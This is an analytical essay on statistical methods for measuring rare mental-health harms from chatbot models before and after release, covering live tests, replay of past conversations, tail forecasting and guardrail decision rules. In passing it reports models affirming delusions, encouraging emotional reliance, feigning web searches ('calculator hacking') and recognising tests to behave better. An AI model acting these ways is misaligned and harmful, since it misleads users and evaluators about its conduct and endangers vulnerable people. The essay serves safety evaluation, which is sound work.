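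OpenAI describes its test conversations as close to a worst case and typically very long, with bad replies from past models in the earlier turns. They therefore show how well a new model recovers after an earlier model has gone along with a delusion, but are less informative about how often the new model would start doing so by itself.

Reweighting cannot turn the 92% into a compliance rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how likely each conversation was to enter the test set, and easy conversations had no chance. A random sample solves this only if the developer draws it from the conversations the rate is meant to describe. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues audited five language models on 2,046 messages drawn at random from about 239,000 in public mental health datasets. Their results apply to those datasets, which mix counseling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations,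 not to what people write to a chatbot.

A hard test set can still reliably show that one model handles a known problem better than another, or that an update has brought back an old failure. If a new model fails on conversations that the old one handled well, the developer should investigate, even if such conversations are extremely rare.

### Scores for minors and mental health in 2026

OpenAI published four scores on self-harm for its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol, which allow a comparison with the previous default model:

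| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard conversations from real use | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Text combined with images | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Standards for users under 18 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long conversations with simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the last test, described earlier, showed a statistically significant decline. In the first test, the conversation is fixed and the grader checks only the final reply. In the test with a simulated user, the user reacts to what the model writes and the grader checks every reply. If OpenAI had run only the first three tests, it would have reported no problem with self-harm.

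For users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol met the standard in 80.8% of cases on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, and in 86.5% on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, up from 72.5%. On emotional reliance, it scored 92.1%, down from 93.7%. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol broadly comparable to GPT-5.5 Instant and said it had observed no statistically significant differences.

That is surprising for a 17-point gain on eating disorders, which would have been significant with 100 independent conversations per model. If the statement covers this category, the test probably had only about 50 per model. OpenAI did not publish the number. If the self-harm test for minors was equally small, even a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate of 6%.

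GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The largest gains were again in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra also did significantly better in conversations about self-harm and violence where no single message reveals the user's intent. Developers have to seek out or construct these conversations because a detector that looks for explicit signs will rarely flag them.

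Later that month, OpenAI added results for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol scored higher than its GPT-5.6 counterpart in all six under-18 categories. Luna scored higher in five, and its decline in the sixth, self-harm, was not statistically significant. In the long simulated conversations, neither model differed significantly from its predecessor, so these results provide no evidence that GPT-6 Sol reversed GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm.

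Such scores go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists updates to both cheaper models in October.

### Enrolling more vulnerable people

In the main example, a live test with this detector needs about 1.1 million randomly chosen users per arm, if reviewers remove the false alarms and grade correctly. Enrolling only flagged users would reduce that to about 6,100 per arm and spare more than a million other people from a possibly worse model. But under either design, close to 700 affected people would get the new model, and about 35 more of them than usual would receive a harmful response.

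The largest developers have little reason to oversample flagged users, since a test arm with 1% of ChatGPT's users already includes thousands of affected people. A company with eight million weekly users would have only 56 affected users in a 1% arm, and would have to give the new model to about 14% of all its users to reach the required number. Companies of this size have the strongest case for enrolling flagged users.

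The best argument for including vulnerable people is that leaving them out only postpones the risk. Medical researchers long excluded pregnant women from most drug trials, so doctors still prescribe many drugs in pregnancy without good evidence that they are safe. If a developer keeps people in crisis out of its tests and then releases the model to everyone, they all get it at once, and nobody is comparing the replies they receive with the old model's. The new model may also be better, in which case the people enrolled in the test benefit first.

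The main objection to oversampling is about consent. Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users in 2012 to study their emotions, and critics objected that accepting a general data policy was not informed consent. Selecting people because software has classified them as psychotic or suicidal is considerably worse. Random assignment at least treats all users alike, whereas oversampling singles people out using an inference they have not agreed to. These people are also at greater risk than other users, and some are too ill to weigh that risk even if asked.

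Asking for consent in the middle of a crisis would be intrusive and could affect the conversation. A developer could instead recruit adults who have had psychotic episodes, perhaps through their clinicians, and ask them while they are well whether a later episode may be part of a test. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone. But the developer could follow up with volunteers outside the chatbot and learn whether any of them came to harm.

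Consent is harder to get for minors because a parent normally has to give it. Asking a parent to enroll a teenager because of signs of suicidal intent would reveal what the teenager had told the chatbot. The developer could avoid this by asking the parents of all teenage users, but the request would have to explain that the teenagers most at risk might be selected. Otherwise, selecting them would go beyond what the parents agreed to.

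Before enrolling people because they are vulnerable, a developer should use methods that don't expose anyone to the new model. If labeled conversations or hard prompts show that the new model is worse for people with delusions, a live test would harm some of them to confirm what the developer already knows. Oversampling is justified only when those methods leave real doubt about which model is better for these people.

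The larger control arm described earlier also reduces the harm. If the developer labels as many users of the old model as it can, the new model's arm needs only about 400 affected people instead of 683, and the expected number of additional harmful responses falls from 34 to 20. The only drawback is that the developer has to read more conversations.

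## Can replaying past conversations measure a rare harm before release?

Replay can measure a rare harm before release if the developer replays enough conversations from the people at risk. The new model answers a message that a user once sent to the old model, and a grader checks the answer. No user sees the answer, so a bad model harms nobody during the test. OpenAI has tried this on more than a million conversations. But OpenAI samples them at random, and 200,000 random messages include only about 20 with signs of psychosis or mania.

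### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The developer draws messages at random from users' recent conversations with the old model. Every eligible message has the same chance, so long conversations come up more often than short ones.
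2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
3. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
4. Software searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) marks those that break a policy. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the result with the forecast.

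The last step turns a safety test into a prediction that can prove wrong.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For OpenAI's other test suites, it did so at least 98.9% of the time.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hate speech to lying about tool use. These included unsafe help with self-harm, replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs (which OpenAI labels "mental health"), and encouragement of emotional reliance.

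### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content. The hard prompts are test conversations that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven.

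That gap comes from only five cases in which the two methods disagreed. The simulation was right in all five, but two equally good methods would split five disagreements that unevenly about 6% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any hard prompt, so the hard prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

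The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their order roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2.

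Williams and colleagues formally compared the simulation with that simple assumption and found no overall advantage for the simulation (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI rightly cares most about large changes, but before a release a developer doesn't know which rates will change.

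The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. They tested this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulated setting had matched the real product perfectly.

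The forecasts OpenAI registered on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, did worse than the final analysis suggests. They were not significantly more accurate than the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64). The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before they looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two mistakes that had made the simulation seem better than it was. The simulation still beats the hard prompts in the corrected analysis (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory.

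### Self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance

The 13 large changes tell a developer nothing about the harms most relevant to vulnerable users. The self-harm rate never changed by a factor of 1.5, and the study made no comparison with hard prompts for mental health or emotional reliance. It did publish forecasts for all three:

| Harmful replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
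|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In each case, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecast. The error for emotional reliance is serious because the forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's real rate, but GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2.

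The errors for mental health and self-harm could easily be due to chance. The forecasts came from about 200,000 conversations, so a rate of 3.1 per 100,000 is about six harmful replies, and 5.5 is about 11. Forecasts based on so few replies are unstable. In an earlier forecast, the simulation predicted that harmful replies about self-harm would fall by more than 80% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but the actual rate fell by 9%. That prediction was based on about two such replies from the newer model.

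### Twenty messages in 200,000

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replaying past conversations can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. That limit is reasonable for noticing that a behavior exists, but much too optimistic for comparing two models. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one example on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

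OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 200,000 messages would include about 20. If the old model gives harmful replies to 10% of these and the new one to 15%, the developer will see about two harmful replies from the old model and three from the new one. Two harmful replies out of 20 are compatible with any true rate from 1% to 32%.

| Aim of a random replay | Messages needed for each model |
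|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of 200,000 replies | 600,000 |
| Detect a doubling of GPT-5.4's rate for mental health | 460,000 |
| Detect a doubling of a failure that occurs in one of 200,000 replies | 4.8 million |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 15% in replies to signs of psychosis or mania | 6.8 million |

The first row applies the rule of three, and the last three use the same 80% power as the live tests in earlier sections. A company the size of OpenAI has enough past messages for any of these samples, and replaying them takes computing time but doesn't expose users to harm. However, a larger sample doesn't correct errors caused by a biased simulation or an inaccurate grader.

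When a harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can greatly distort its measured rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that harmful replies in the mental health category would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are higher than the 0.01% of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025. The difference could arise because the category covers more than those messages, because users changed, or because the grader raised false alarms. A grader that wrongly marks one acceptable reply in 5,000 as harmful would produce a rate of 0.02% even if the model never failed. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behavior.

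The fall in that category was one of two changes that OpenAI found significant, using a threshold of 0.1 and no correction for the number of categories. If OpenAI tracked the same 11 kinds of disallowed content as in the earlier study, about one would pass that threshold by chance alone.

OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so errors that affect both models equally cancel out. It couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real use because it had since changed the simulation too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates.

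### Replaying flagged conversations

A developer can run a detector over past conversations, have people remove the false alarms, and replay only the real cases. This avoids replaying millions of random messages to reach the few hundred that matter. The detector from earlier sections has 11% precision, so reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 6,300 flagged users to find 700 with signs of psychosis or mania.

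The developer can then replay those 700 conversations with every candidate model, whereas each live test requires finding affected users again. But the collection becomes outdated as users and topics change, and it is no longer a fair test of a model that the developer has trained on it.

The developer should select conversations by the user's words alone, because a set built around the old model's failures, like OpenAI's hard prompts, can favor the new model. If the developer also knows each conversation's chance of selection, it can correct for oversampling and estimate how often the harm would occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for future versions of their method.

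Replaying flagged conversations doesn't help with cases the detector misses, such as users who write about self-harm in coded language. The developer should therefore also replay a random sample of unflagged conversations, mainly to look for unexpected kinds of failure.

### Giving both models the same conversations

In a live test, the two models talk to different people, so some of the difference in their results comes from the people. Both models can answer the same messages in a replay. If one user describes a delusion in a way that any model handles badly, both models face that difficulty, and it no longer adds noise to the comparison.

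Suppose that two models each answer 300 messages from people with signs of psychosis or mania, one message per person. The old model fails on 30 (10%) and the new one on 45 (15%):

| | New model acceptable | New model harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model acceptable | 245 | 25 | 270 |
| Old model harmful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 255 | 45 | 300 |

The 265 messages on which both models succeeded or both failed don't show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If the models were equally good, each of those 35 would be as likely to favor one model as the other, like a coin toss. With b messages on which only the new model failed and c on which only the old one did, the test statistic is

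(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 10)² / 35 = 6.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and here the p-value is 0.011. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly gives 0.017. If the same 30 and 45 failures had come from two separate groups of 300 people each, the p-value would have been 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level.

With this amount of overlap, a replay needs about 365 relevant messages for 80% power, compared with 683 affected users in each arm of a live test. If the two models' failures were independent, the replay would need about 690 messages. That is still about half as many people's conversations as the live test would use, because both models respond to each message.

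The advantage therefore depends on how often the models fail on the same messages, which the developer can learn from a small pilot. The developer can also have each model answer every message ten times, which reduces the effect of randomness in the replies. A live test would have to send people ten answers to each message to do the same.

Pairing also removes the effect of timing, because both models answer the same messages in the same simulated setting. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's rate of misbehavior often varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this variation.

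OpenAI could probably learn more from its own data by pairing the two models' replies to each message. Its GPT-5.6 comparison used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of replies as independent. If both models answered the same messages, McNemar's test would have been more likely to detect a real difference.

### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation replays a person's past conversation with the old model and stops after the new model's first reply. The user can't respond to that reply, so the method can't show whether a conversation with the new model would get worse over 200 messages or whether a person would grow dependent over several weeks.

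This can hide a large difference between two models. Suppose that each model begins to affirm a user's delusion in 1% of replies when its previous reply was sound. After the old model has affirmed the delusion once, it does so again in half of its next replies. The new model does so again in 90%. (These rates are invented.) In a long conversation, the share of harmful replies settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5) = 2.0% for the old model

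0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) = 9.1% for the new model

In a replay, the new model continues the old model's conversations, and in 98% of them the previous reply was sound. The new model would give a harmful reply in 1% of those conversations and in 90% of the other 2%, or about 2.7% overall. The developer would expect a modest increase in harmful replies, but after release the rate would be more than four times as high as before.

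This effect may partly explain the poor forecast for emotional reliance, which develops over many messages. It can't explain the whole error, which was threefold, because Williams and colleagues attribute anything beyond about 2.5-fold to the simulated setting. In their preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But they give no separate result for delusions or reliance, and most kinds of misbehavior on their list, such as lying about a tool, don't need a long build-up.

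The build-up of a conversation seems to matter for self-harm, since OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol significantly worse than its predecessor only in long conversations with simulated users. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in these conversations.

OpenAI designs its simulated users to be difficult, and they may not behave like people in a crisis. A developer could combine replay with simulation by starting from real flagged conversations and having a simulated user continue each one for 20 or 50 messages. The developer would first have to check that the simulated user responds to the old model much as the real person did.

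### Conversations that a replay leaves out

OpenAI replays only conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It also excludes Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history, as well as business accounts and conversations with attached files. Some of these exclusions could leave out people in crisis more often than other users. For example, someone ashamed of suicidal thoughts may prefer a Temporary Chat, and someone who believes they have made a great discovery may attach a file of notes about it.

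The study also covered only Thinking models. The August update replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model for everyday chats, but OpenAI's safety document for the update contains no Deployment Simulation. If people in crisis mostly use the default model, the forecasts published so far leave out most of their conversations.

A replay can't include messages that only the new model would have prompted, such as those from guarded users who mention their delusions only to a warm chatbot. It also leaves out people who stopped using the old model because it served them badly.

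A replay can test the model on its own better than a live test, because it can bypass the router that sends crisis messages to a safer model. OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5 were for the model without its other safeguards, and the company expected lower rates of harmful replies in the real product. A developer needs to know the rates both with and without the safeguards, because the safeguards might fail.

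### What outside researchers can replay

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's conversations, so OpenAI tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had several OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations.

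The WildChat forecasts were surprisingly good for such old data. Williams and colleagues report that they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But about one in 20 forecasts missed by a factor of more than 11.

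WildChat's volunteers probably don't represent people in crisis. They agreed in advance that strangers could read what they wrote, and a person hiding suicidal thoughts from their family has good reason to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll likewise expected that voluntarily shared chats might not represent more sensitive uses. The conversations are also short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% contain at most two user messages and 3% are just a single greeting, so the collection is of little use for studying delusions that develop over hundreds of messages.

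Even if the volunteers were typical, the sample would be too small. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the 100,000 replayed messages would include about ten with signs of psychosis or mania. Replaying one message from each of the million conversations would yield about 100, short of the 365 needed for the paired comparison.

The same problem limits comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts each and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated safety tests, and the two comparisons ranked them almost identically. But 10,000 prompts would contain about one message from someone with signs of psychosis or mania, so a model could rank first overall and still be the worst of the 15 for these users.

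Outside researchers would do better to collect fewer, more relevant conversations. They could ask people who have recovered from a psychotic episode to donate their chats from that time, with names removed. The donors wouldn't be a random sample either, but a few hundred such conversations would be enough to compare two models.

### Extrapolating to the worst cases

Some failures are so serious that a developer wants to know whether they will happen at all. A model that explains a suicide method to one user in a million may never do so in 1,000 replayed conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures from a much smaller test.

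The first step is to estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the model will give a harmful reply. This is more informative than grading a single reply, which would usually be acceptable whether the probability was 1% or zero. To estimate the probability, the developer can generate hundreds of replies to each prompt or use importance sampling, which takes less computing time.

The next step is to look at how the probability rises among the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for large n

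−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where the developer estimates C and k from the ten worst prompts in the test. In other words, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of a harmful reply above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it continues to fall by a third at each step, the forecast is as follows:

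| Worst prompt in | −ln Q(n) | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.4 | 26% |

No prompt in the test was especially dangerous, but among a million users the developer should expect one to send a message that gets a harmful reply about a quarter of the time.

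Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They have not tried it on conversations about suicide or delusions, and their largest extrapolation was a thousandfold.

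A tenfold error is too large for choosing between two similar models. A forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%, and a new model may well differ from the old one by much less. The method is more useful as a warning that a model with a clean test record will probably produce a catastrophic reply once millions of people use it.

The forecast also assumes that users will send the same mix of messages after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when it changes. In a chatbot used by people in crisis, the mix could change because the new model is warmer, or because a news story sends thousands of frightened people to the chatbot with the same belief. The forecast is fitted to only ten prompts, so leaving out one unusual kind of message can change the whole forecast.

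Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast after release, using the messages users are sending at that point. This would reduce the problem of a changing mix of messages, but people in crisis would already be talking to the new model.

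## When should a safety metric stop a live test or block a release?

A developer should release a new model only if the live test rules out any worsening larger than a limit it set in advance, and should stop the test early if the model is clearly doing harm. Releasing a model unless the test shows a statistically significant worsening is a much weaker rule. With 100,000 users per arm, that rule would let through about three quarters of the models that raise the rate of harmful responses to people with signs of psychosis or mania from 10% to 15%.

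That rate is an example of a guardrail metric, which must not get worse even if the main metric improves.

### Two tests for a guardrail metric

A deterioration test starts from the assumption that the new model is no worse than the old one, and the developer blocks the release only if the data contradict this. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse by at least a set margin, and the developer releases it only if the data contradict that. If d is the observed rise in the rate of harmful responses and s is its standard error, the rules at a one-sided 5% level are

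deterioration test: block if d − 1.645s > 0

non-inferiority test: release only if d + 1.645s < margin

A small test has a large standard error, which makes it hard to block a model under the deterioration rule and hard to release one under the non-inferiority rule. The table shows roughly how often a new model would be released under each rule if the old one fails 10% of affected users and the margin is one percentage point.

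| Rule | Affected users per arm | New model fails 10% | New model fails 11% | New model fails 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 70 | 95% | 93% | 77% |
| Deterioration | 11,100 | 95% | 22% | Almost never |
| Non-inferiority | 70 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Non-inferiority | 11,100 | 80% | 5% | Almost never |

With 70 affected users per arm, the deterioration rule allows the release of almost every model, while the non-inferiority rule blocks almost every model, even those exactly as safe as the old one. Under the non-inferiority rule, a developer therefore needs a larger test to give a safe model a fair chance of release.

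The figure of 11,100 comes from requiring that an equally good model pass 80% of the time. For that, the margin has to equal 1.645 + 0.84 standard errors. Each arm's variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so

n = 2 × 0.09 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.01² ≈ 11,100

At a prevalence of 0.07%, that is about 15.9 million users per arm, 16 times as many as it takes to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. OpenAI could run this test with 2% of ChatGPT's October 2025 users in each arm. A company with eight million weekly users would have too few even if it put half of them in each arm, though it would have just enough for a margin of two points.

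Finding and grading the cases also takes a lot of work. With the earlier detector's 11% precision, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 100,000 flagged users per arm. A replay takes less work because both models answer the same messages. If two thirds of each model's failures occur on messages where the other model also fails, a replay needs about 4,100 relevant conversations and exposes nobody to the new model. It can't show how conversations develop after the first reply, so the developer still needs a live test, but perhaps a smaller one to check for large surprises.

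Making the new model safer can reduce the number of test users needed by more than any statistical refinement. A model that fails 8% of affected users is three percentage points below the limit instead of one, so it needs only about 1,100 affected users per arm, or 1.6 million users, for an 80% chance of passing.

### Choosing the margin

If each of the 560,000 people affected in a week got one relevant reply, even a margin of one percentage point would allow 5,600 more harmful responses every week. Whoever sets the margin has to decide how many of these to accept, because that number can't be determined by statistics.

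Drug researchers face the same problem when they test a new drug against an established one, and they often choose a margin that preserves most of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. A chatbot developer could protect its past improvements in the same way. If an earlier update had cut the rate of harmful responses from 20% to 7%, a margin of 1.3 points would preserve nine tenths of that gain.

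A developer could also argue that the new model's benefits outweigh the extra harmful responses. This argument is most convincing when the people exposed to the harm also benefit, for instance if the model responds slightly worse to delusions but recognizes suicidal intent much better. It is less convincing when the benefit is a slightly better answer for hundreds of millions of other users. The developer would then have to decide how many better answers outweigh one affirmed delusion, and few companies would want to publish that number.

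The margin should also depend on the old model's failure rate. If the old model fails only 2% of affected users, a one-point margin would allow harmful responses to increase by half. Limiting the increase to a tenth requires a margin of 0.2 points and about 87 million users per arm. A fixed limit on the relative increase therefore makes very safe models the hardest to replace. When the failure rate is low, a developer may have to accept a larger relative increase, and it should say so openly.

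A product team with a launch date has a reason to choose a wide margin, so it would be better for safety staff without launch targets to set it, with advice from clinicians and people who have had psychotic episodes. They should write the margin down before the test, because once the results are in, it is easy to justify one just wide enough for the model to pass.

If a rule allows each update to raise the failure rate by up to one percentage point over the current model, five updates in a row can raise it from 10% to 15%. To prevent this, the developer can also set a fixed ceiling on the failure rate, or compare each candidate with the safest earlier model instead of the current one.

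### Several guardrails at once

A developer who worries about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance needs at least three guardrail metrics. The music-streaming company Spotify has a standard rule for combining many metrics into one decision. According to Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, it recommends releasing a change if and only if:

1. at least one success metric improves significantly
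2. every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test
3. no metric shows a significant deterioration
4. no quality check fails, such as the check that each arm has the expected number of users

Testers who use many metrics usually make each test stricter to avoid false alarms, as with the Bonferroni correction for subgroups. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) proves that guardrail metrics don't need this correction. If a new model is worse for people with delusions by more than the margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail by luck. It must pass every guardrail to be released, so adding more guardrails can only lower its chance of release.

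Adding guardrails also makes a good model more likely to fail at least one, so the developer has to raise the power of each test. If each non-inferiority test has 80% power and the metrics are independent, a good model passes three guardrails 51% of the time (0.8³), five 33% of the time and ten 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the tolerated chance of missing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one, which leaves a share for the success metric. With three guardrails and an overall power target of 80%, each test is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model (20% / 4), so it needs 95% power.

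This raises the required number of affected users from 11,100 to about 19,500 per arm. For psychosis and mania, the rarest of the three conditions, that means about 28 million users per arm instead of 15.9 million.

Schultzberg and colleagues also simulated 100,000 tests, each with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. When the metrics were independent, a truly good change passed the whole decision rule only 26% of the time without any correction. Making the individual tests stricter, as a conventional correction would, raised this only to 32%, while the power correction raised it to 86%. If the guardrails are closely related, the power correction is more cautious than necessary, and the developer tests on more users than it needs.

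Spotify's rule requires a success metric to improve, so a new chatbot model that is much safer for suicidal users but no more popular would never qualify. A chatbot developer can fix this by counting safety as a success metric too.

The other problem is that Spotify divides the false alarm rate among its deterioration tests, because each test is another chance to block a harmless change. If 14 tests share a 5% rate, each gets 0.36%. A deterioration test with 683 affected users per arm would then detect the rise from 10% to 15% only 54% of the time, instead of 88% at the full 5% rate. Dividing the rate may be sensible for a music app, but a chatbot developer should give its most serious safety metrics their own false alarm rate.

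### The cost of each mistake

The effect of the usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power depends on the test. In a deterioration test, they give a harmless model a 5% chance of being blocked and a harmful one a 20% chance of getting through. If harmful and harmless models were equally common, these error rates would make sense only if the developer considered a needless delay four times as bad as a missed harm.

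Swapping the false alarm and miss rates doesn't require more users. A one-sided test with about 540 affected users per arm has 80% power to detect the rise from 10% to 15% at a 5% false alarm rate, and 95% power at a 20% false alarm rate. At the 20% rate, however, the developer would block one in five harmless models.

A developer can choose more carefully by estimating what each mistake would cost. If a missed harm is k times as bad as a needless delay, releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

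probability that the model is harmful < 1 / (1 + k)

Suppose that one new model in ten raises the failure rate from 10% to 15%, that the others are harmless, and that k is 20. The developer should then release a model only if the probability of harm is below 4.8%. Passing a deterioration test with 70 affected users per arm lowers that probability only from 10% to 8.3%, which is still too high for release. Passing the same test with 683 affected users per arm lowers it to 1.4%, which is low enough.

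k depends on what people would lose during the delay. In this example, a missed harm would lead to 28,000 more harmful responses a week among ChatGPT's users, or 280,000 if OpenAI took ten weeks to notice. Suppose the new model also lowers the rate of harmful responses from 10% to 8% for the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent. Each week of delay would then lead to 24,000 harmful responses that the new model would have avoided, or 96,000 over four weeks. If all harmful responses are equally bad, k is only about 3, and the developer should release a model with a 10% risk of harm even without a test.

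The best argument against adding more guardrails, or making them more sensitive, is that they can block a model that is safer than the one it would replace. For example, a safety team may block a model over an uncertain result for emotional reliance while the old model keeps giving suicidal people worse answers. With ten independent deterioration tests at the 5% level, a model that made nothing worse would still fail at least one about 40% of the time. Testing on more users wouldn't change this, because each test's false alarm rate stays at 5% however large the test is. The developer should therefore block releases only for a few serious harms, and treat a bad result on any other metric as a reason to investigate.

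However, a company can nearly always say that its new model is better for somebody, so its evidence that the model benefits vulnerable users should be as strong as the evidence it demands for harm.

### Looking at the data more than once

A developer should not wait until the planned end of a test to find out whether a new model is harming people. In the 10%-to-15% example, with 683 affected users per arm, the new model gives about 34 more people a harmful response than the old model would have. If the new model failed 30% of affected users, the excess would be about 137 people.

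A developer who checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. The difference between the arms varies randomly as data come in, and each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. With a 5% threshold, five evenly spaced checks raise the false alarm rate to 14%, and ten raise it to 19%. If the developer kept checking forever, a false alarm would be certain.

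Group-sequential tests prevent repeated checks from raising the false alarm rate by making each check stricter. The developer fixes the number of checks in advance and chooses thresholds that keep the overall rate at 5%. With five checks, the Pocock method requires a difference of 2.41 standard errors each time, instead of the 1.96 used for a single check. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires 4.56 at the first check and gradually less after that, ending at 2.04.

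The O'Brien–Fleming method adds about 3% to the maximum size of the test, while the Pocock method adds 23%. But the Pocock method is more likely to stop a test of a dangerous model early. If the new model fails 30% of affected users, the Pocock method stops the test at the first check about 99% of the time, compared with 40% for O'Brien–Fleming. In the 10%-to-15% example, it also reduces the average number of extra harmful responses from 34 to about 27.

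Other methods let the developer check the results as often as it likes. A simple one keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the software gives each user an equal chance of getting either model and the models are equally safe, each harmful response is equally likely to come from either one. The developer multiplies the score by 1.2 for each harmful response from the new model and by 0.8 for each one from the old model, counting one reply per person, and stops the test if the score reaches 20.

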